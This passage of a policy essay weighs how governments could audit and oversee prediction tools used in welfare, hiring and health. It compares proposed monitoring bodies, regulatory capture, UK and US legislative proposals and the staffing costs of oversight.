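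The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but a social worker who heard only that figure would trust the tool's flags far too much. Only about three children in 1,000 enter such a programme. The tool alerts staff to the top 5% of scores, and at that threshold it caught 73% of the children who entered one. For every 1,000 children, it therefore flags 50 and catches about two of the three, a precision of around 4%. Some of the other 48 may still need help. The tool also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of both training and testing.

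The institutions that commissioned this audit never released it. Eticas did publish its audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the tool was right about 68% of the men it flagged and 39% of the women it flagged.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is a lack of funding, and that skilled auditors will appear once someone pays for audits. A development bank or an aid agency chose to pay for each of Eticas's audits in these regions, and none was legally required. Brazil's national AI plan allots less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion to oversight and governance. Eticas also completed 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region on modest budgets and found something to improve in every system.

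Lack of money explains a good deal of the weak oversight, but probably less than the study claims. Amnesty International, which is not short of funds by local standards, had to abandon an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it could not get access. The study itself calls state capacity the hardest constraint, since a landslide warning is useless if nobody can evacuate the village. Eticas would also gain work if funders made audits compulsory.

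The paper's main proposal is still a good one. A development bank that pays for a prediction tool could require an independent evaluation, include the cost in the project's budget, and specify in the contract that the results will be public. The paper identifies no major funder that makes evaluation a binding condition. A funder could do so without a new law, and would learn whether the tool it paid for works.

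Galdon Clavell and Magaard also complain that national AI safety institutes, with average budgets of about $10 million, are not designed to examine tools already in use. They are largely right, although NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, has published work on how to monitor deployed systems, which costs much less than monitoring them.

### Doing more with the same people

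Headcount is in some ways a poor measure of oversight. Six researchers collected New York's scattered bias audits, and a handful of journalists and politicians exposed the Dutch benefits scandal despite resistance from a large tax authority. A small team with a right to the records can achieve more than a large one that relies on voluntary disclosure.

A legal right of access helps an audit office complete more audits, but it doesn't make up for a severe staff shortage. Suppose an office with ten specialists completes 20 audits a year, and each audit takes 100 working days: 30 for negotiating access, 30 for reading documents and analysing data, and 40 for interviews and checking a sample of cases. If a legal right of access cut the negotiations to five days, the office could complete almost 27 audits a year, about as many as if it had hired three more specialists. With seven of its ten posts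 empty, it would complete only eight, even with that right.

Training existing inspectors is the most practical way to add staff quickly. A bank supervisor who knows how lending goes wrong can learn to read a table of errors much faster than a data scientist can learn banking. Trained inspectors could take over the 920 days of shorter checks in the audit office's plan, which would save the specialists nearly half a year. CMS reasonably doubts that most European authorities could understand a system's source code, but for most prediction tools, inspectors will learn more from scores and outcomes than from code. When a case needs deeper expertise, national authorities can ask the EU's scientific panel of independent experts for advice.

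Regulators are also turning to AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority oversees the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Its chief executive said in June 2026 that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where the regulator draws on a billion rows of data a day. It also plans to use generative AI to sort information firms send in.

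AI could save the audit office a lot of time on documents and data. If it cut that part of an audit from 30 days to ten, the office would complete 25 audits a year instead of 20. If the office also had the legal power, it would complete 36 a year and get through all 126 tools in about three and a half years, even without sorting them. The 40 days of interviews and casework would then make up most of each audit, and some of that work will be hard to hand over to AI. In its August 2026 AI strategy, GAO (2026) says that AI cannot replace first-hand evidence from site visits and that people will stay in charge of critical decisions.

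Software that ranks firms for inspection is itself a prediction tool. A regulator that uses it should reserve some visits for firms chosen at random, as the welfare office does with unflagged claims, and publish the same error counts it would expect from a bank.

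## Designing an independent monitoring body

Because of legal and contractual limits, METR could not search OpenAI's systems and New York City had no list of the employers that use hiring software. More staff would not have removed those limits. Since at least 2016, researchers and politicians have proposed new bodies with stronger powers, and several proposals were before legislators in late 2026.

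### Choices that decide what a body can do

A monitoring body can license tools before use, audit them in use, investigate failures or coordinate other regulators. Licensing can stop a welfare office from adopting a bad tool, but it also delays every good one. Auditing can catch errors as they happen, while investigation explains them after they have done harm. Coordination costs the least to run, but it achieves nothing if the other regulators ignore the body's advice.

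The body's scope can be defined by the technology used or by the type of decision made. An "AI regulator" would have had a weak claim to jurisdiction over Robodebt, which used a fixed calculation to raise false debts. A body responsible for automated decisions about income, work, medical care and liberty would have covered it. This scope would also avoid disputes over whether a regression counts as AI.

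The monitoring body's staff need a legal right to enter premises, copy records, question employees and order an office to keep its logs. They also need to test the live tool, because even a policy document that describes a careful review of every flag won't show what the tool does with a claimant whose form has a blank field.

Whoever can dismiss the head of a monitoring body can influence its findings. In the UK, ministers need the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can end it early. Either arrangement would suit a body that has to criticise government departments.

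A minister who dislikes a report can also put pressure on the body by cutting the next year's grant. A levy on the organisations that use the tools avoids this, as long as a formula fixes the amount and the body earns nothing extra by approving more products. The law should also make publication the default and let the body decide on any redactions, since METR had to give OpenAI that power.

### Four models and what became of them

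In *The Dangers of Faulty, Biased, or Malicious Algorithms Requires Independent Oversight* (2016), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed three forms of independent oversight: a review of plans before an organisation builds a major system, continuous monitoring like that of bank supervisors, and an inquiry after a serious failure. He later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board similar to the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

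Congress has not created an independent body to monitor deployed AI and prediction tools. The closest American example was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 to examine major computer break-ins. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a harsh report in 2024 on Microsoft's security. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of phone networks. Because an executive order had created the board, the next administration could end its work without asking Congress.

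In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would sort algorithms by how predictable and dangerous they are. Most would face only standards or disclosure rules, but developers of the riskiest would have to show before sale that their products were safe and effective for their intended use. No US agency can require such proof across all sectors, though the idea has resurfaced in bills on advanced models.

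Licensing suits a drug better than a fraud score, because a drug works in much the same way in two neighbouring towns, while a fraud score becomes less precise where fraud is rarer. National approval could confirm that the supplier tested its product competently, but each office would still need its own test.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that requiring audits is not enough. They recommended a national incident reporting system to show auditors where to look, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and help them get access. Companies would also have to act on the results. New York City and the EU adopted the audits without the supervision. Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors, as do the large online platforms that must be audited yearly under the EU's Digital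 Services Act.

The best evidence for supervising auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show the effect of random assignment alone. An impact ratio is also harder to recheck than chimney smoke, because the second auditor needs the employer's records.

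Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would leave most of the checking to private firms. In their proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators. Every company covered must buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any whose clients miss the target. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they had a certificate from such a body, but it did not pass that year.

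Private regulators could act faster because they can hire specialists at market salaries, but companies may choose whichever regulator demands the least of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities paid officially recognized credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lax regulation by measuring results, but nobody yet collects those results for hiring tools.

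### What older watchdogs show

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, and the Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at chemical plants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor had approved. The budgets in the table are for 2024 or 2025.

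| | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $140 million | About $14 million | About $400 million |
| Source | Congress | Congress | Fees on listed companies and brokers |
| Main powers | Enter sites, subpoena records, publish causes | Much the same | Set standards, inspect audit firms, fine or ban them |
| Main limit | Can only recommend changes | Can only recommend changes | Another agency controls its members and budget |

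Recipients act on more than four-fifths of the recommendations made by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board has a reputation for correctly identifying the causes of accidents, and a regulator that rejects its advice has to explain why after the next crash. The Chemical Safety Board has similar powers but a tenth of the money. It has had long periods with a backlog of unfinished investigations, and the White House proposed closing it in the 2026 budget.

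The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% the following year. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the typical audit is better than these figures suggest. But two decades of supervision have not made poor audits rare, and a supervisor of AI auditors would start with far fewer agreed standards. The PCAOB's practice of keeping its criticisms of a firm's internal controls private for a year, and publishing them only if the firm has not fixed the problems, is worth copying.

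From 2015 to 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG, some of whom had worked for the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB's inspectors planned to review. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. A body that monitors AI would hire from a small pool of specialists who often move between government and companies, so it would need to bar its inspectors for a long period from working for firms they have just inspected.

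### The models against three failures

The next table covers three failures: the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud tool, New York's uninformative hiring audits, and the inquiry whose terms OpenAI helped set. The entries are judgements about what each model would probably have done.

| Model | Unlisted tool | Weak hiring audit | Inquiry limited by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's board | Finds it if the office submits its plans or something goes wrong | Could examine the tool, but has no hold over the auditor | Chooses its own questions, and demands records if the law allows |
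| Tutt's agency | Makes use without approval unlawful, but still has to notice it | Tests the tool itself before sale | Has little hold over a model the company never meant to sell |
| Raji and colleagues' supervised auditors | May hear of it through an incident report | Rechecks the audit and can suspend the auditor | Gives an accredited investigator a right of access |
| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | Have no contact with an office that never signs up | Risk their licence if clients' results are poor | Have access by contract, but don't want to lose the client |
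| Stronger GAO and inspectors general | Search federal offices and contracts | Have no role in private hiring | Have no role unless a federal contract is involved |

Unlisted tools are the hardest to oversee, because most of these bodies wait for an application, a report or a customer before they act. Only an auditor with the right to search offices that have declared nothing is likely to find them. The same body could also repeat weak audits and use legal powers to overcome restrictions on inquiries, and it could do all of this without licensing tools.

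### The British proposals

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes an independent statutory body that would take complaints from the public, monitor harms, issue codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Providers of high-risk systems would need approval before releasing them. Parliament would ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details.

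*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants broad principles in the law and the detail in codes that officials can update faster. Everyone in the supply chain would have duties to look for risks, according to their role. The proposed ban would also cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that could escape human control. That would make one regulator responsible for both welfare scores and the most powerful models. The two jobs need different skills, and ministers would probably give welfare scores less attention.

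The medicines regulator came up repeatedly in hearings of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, argued that drugs and AI are both big businesses that can do great good and great damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, rejected the comparison in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript from February. He thought AI was closer to the internet or to statistical methods in general. Existing laws apply to AI as they would to a simple regression, and regulators mostly check compliance after release. The AI Security Institute also does voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release.

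In July 2024 the UK government promised a law on the most powerful AI models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that in January 2025 the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said it would consult shortly. By September 2026 it had introduced no such bill. A law on the most powerful models would not have covered most hiring or benefits tools anyway.

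The committee's report gave the government two months to reply. In October, the minister, Narayan (2026), recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that new laws need expert institutions, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The example is a good argument for the committee's regulator, but the promise does not commit the government to any particular law.

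A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, added to the pressure on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for advanced AI, including no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that companies can decline to cooperate with it. It thinks no single approach is enough and recommends five together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The gaps it identifies in independent checking, incident reporting and redress apply equally to prediction tools, but it wrote its recommendations for advanced models.

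Other proposals are smaller. Lord Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, drafted a private bill for an AI Authority. His *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) includes monitoring how well the whole regulatory framework works among the authority's tasks. *An Ethical AI Future*, from the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, proposes a central body that would convene the existing regulators, make sure they have enough money and powers, and fill the gaps between them.

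### The American proposals

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the board would evaluate risks and set binding standards for advanced AI, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost a company about $91 million. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

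Other senators have been negotiating a broader law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, which is close to Tutt's licensing. It would also override state AI laws. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits of advanced models and for states to keep the right to go further. The second request matters more for prediction tools, because a federal law about advanced models could cancel state rules on hiring software without replacing them.

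The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. There is a case for this because the department's main job is to promote American business, but the agency's independence would be limited. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress may no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress could still require a fixed budget, open publication and members from both parties, but it could not stop a president from dismissing a board that had embarrassed a favoured company.

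Presidents had begun to use this power before the ruling. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In May 2025 the White House removed the vice-chair of the NTSB.

Building the monitoring body on the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would give it some protection from the president, because GAO works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. GAO can already sue a federal agency for records. Congress could fund a larger technical unit, tell GAO to audit a random sample of high-impact tools each year, and make agencies publish a deadline for carrying out each recommendation they accept. It could also ask inspectors general to search their own departments for unlisted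 tools and send the results to GAO, so that the findings would not be lost if an inspector general were dismissed. But Congress can also weaken GAO, and in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half. GAO also has no general authority over private employers or state welfare offices.

### An international body

National bodies have limited reach. The UK's business committee notes that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a Finnish-Norwegian initiative also seeks an international monitoring body. In November, several research and campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the Canadian plan. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, also asks the EU to build its own capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing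 power and test results.

An international AI monitoring body would depend on access to the systems it monitors. International nuclear inspectors can enter a plant because its government has agreed to let them in, and an AI body would need the same consent from the US and Chinese governments. Without it, the body could only compile what companies and governments chose to send. That would still help with incidents that cross borders, but a Danish claimant with a complaint about a benefits tool needs an office in Denmark that can handle it.

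### The case for relying on existing regulators

Three British regulators argued against a single AI regulator, with some reservations, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned them in February 2026. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said his organisation already had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning and understood its own sectors well. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said AI "is not one thing", since it includes both facial recognition and chatbots. She wanted the government to fund the existing bodies properly first. Her commission's budget had been frozen since 2012, which amounted to a 35% cut over the past decade.

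A new regulator would have to recruit from existing regulators, and while its staff learned each sector, companies would face two sets of questions about every tool. A lender might satisfy the financial regulator by keeping a model stable, only for the AI regulator to require a change.

New bodies take a long time to set up. Congress provided for the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998. In the UK, an official review recommended a stronger regulator for company auditors in 2018, but Parliament had not created it by the end of 2025. Someone whose welfare payment was wrongly stopped would gain more from two extra investigators this year than from a new institution in 2033.

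Rules also accumulate. Caputo cites an American limit on fine particles in the air. Officials took three years to change one number, and had to deal with 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. An approval process for software could become just as slow, and people would go without good tools while they waited.

A rough calculation suggests that licensing makes sense only for tools that can do severe damage. Suppose approval delays every tool by six months and, generously, that it catches all the bad ones. Delaying a tool that saves £1.2 million a year, like the invented welfare office's, would lose £600,000 in savings. If a bad tool would do £6 million of harm before anyone stopped it, licensing pays for itself only if at least one tool in eleven is that bad. If a bad tool would do just £600,000 of harm, at least half of all tools would have to be bad.

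In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that the UK did not need a new AI regulator and that all regulators must adapt instead, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. Computer Weekly reported that Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, agreed in 2024 that it was right to work through existing regulators, but told the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers.

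### What that case leaves out

The regulators' evidence also showed that none of the three can refuse approval to a new AI product. Organisations must tell the ICO in advance about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it cannot veto them. Stephenson said regulation was weaker in social security than in healthcare. The tax authority had used data to identify people who appeared to be claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of those cases they had not left for good. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, so the travel records missed their return.

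Benefits and hiring have no sector regulator, so oversight there cannot rely on a regulator's knowledge of the field. A new body limited to those two fields would duplicate little existing work, and the ICO and the equality commission could pass it the cases that depend on whether a tool works.

Asking existing regulators to cooperate has not been enough either. The 2020 committee doubted that they could cope without guidance from a central body, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. The committee wanted the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to provide that guidance and to be established in law. The centre never got that legal basis. It was renamed, became a unit inside a government department, and could not compel regulators to act.

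The concern about delay is fair mainly for licensing, because an auditing body does not delay a launch. Such a body can start with a handful of inspectors, as the factory inspectorate did, and grow if they find enough problems.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees, which can happen without bribery. Inspectors may depend on a company for information and hope to work there, and they hear from its lawyers every week but almost never from claimants. In one extreme case, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval for the 737 MAX, and Boeing staff withheld information about a flight-control system that then contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

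A single regulator for all of AI would let companies focus their lobbying on one body, whereas a company that wins over one of a dozen regulators still has to face the rest. But a single body is easier for journalists and parliamentary committees to watch, and a small sector regulator with two AI specialists may depend even more on what suppliers tell it.

Pressure on a monitoring body can come from the government itself. Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, published in September 2026, warns of "state capture" through partnerships with large technology companies. It cites about 1,500 public AI contracts in the UK, worth a reported £3.35 billion. A minister who has promised savings from a fraud tool has much the same interest in a lenient report as the tool's supplier. British regulators also have a duty to consider economic growth, which both the minister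 and the supplier can cite to argue for leniency.

No rule eliminates capture, but some make it easier to detect. The body could publish its error counts for every tool it clears, and a second auditor could repeat a random tenth of its work each year. If the second auditor kept finding faults the body had missed, Parliament would have evidence of either capture or incompetence and could act without deciding which.

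### What a small body would cost

Suppose a country has 300 tools that can stop someone's income, cost them a job or deny them medical care. A monitoring body audits each every three years, investigates ten failures a year and searches 100 offices for unlisted tools. Each specialist works 200 days a year.

| Task | Days of work a year | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 full audits of 100 days each | 10,000 | 50 |
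| 10 investigations of 200 days each | 2,000 | 10 |
| 100 searches of 10 days each | 1,000 | 5 |
| Total | 13,000 | 65 |

The work would cost £11.7 million a year, at £180,000 for each specialist. Lawyers, computing and administration might add half as much again, bringing the total to about £17.6 million, close to the budget of the UK's equality commission. A levy split equally would come to about £58,500 a tool, or 5% of what the welfare office's tool saves. This would be too much for a small charity or clinic, so the levy should rise with the number of people the tool scores.

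Licensing would need more staff. If each of the 300 tools changed enough every year to need a new approval, and each approval took 100 days of specialist work, the body would need 150 specialists for approvals alone. It could reduce that number by requiring approval only for large changes. Caputo suggests a similar rule for American agencies, under which a large enough change to a model would count as a change to the regulation the model applies and would require the same public process.

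A government can start a monitoring body as a small unit inside an existing regulator. In the UK, Parliament could first require the ICO to take any complaint about an automated decision that no other regulator accepts, and give it a unit of ten investigators with the power to test whether the tool's predictions are right. The ICO is already gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. If the unit worked, a later law could make it independent, with its own head and levy. If its first 50 random checks found few problems, Parliament would have avoided the cost of setting up a separate regulator.
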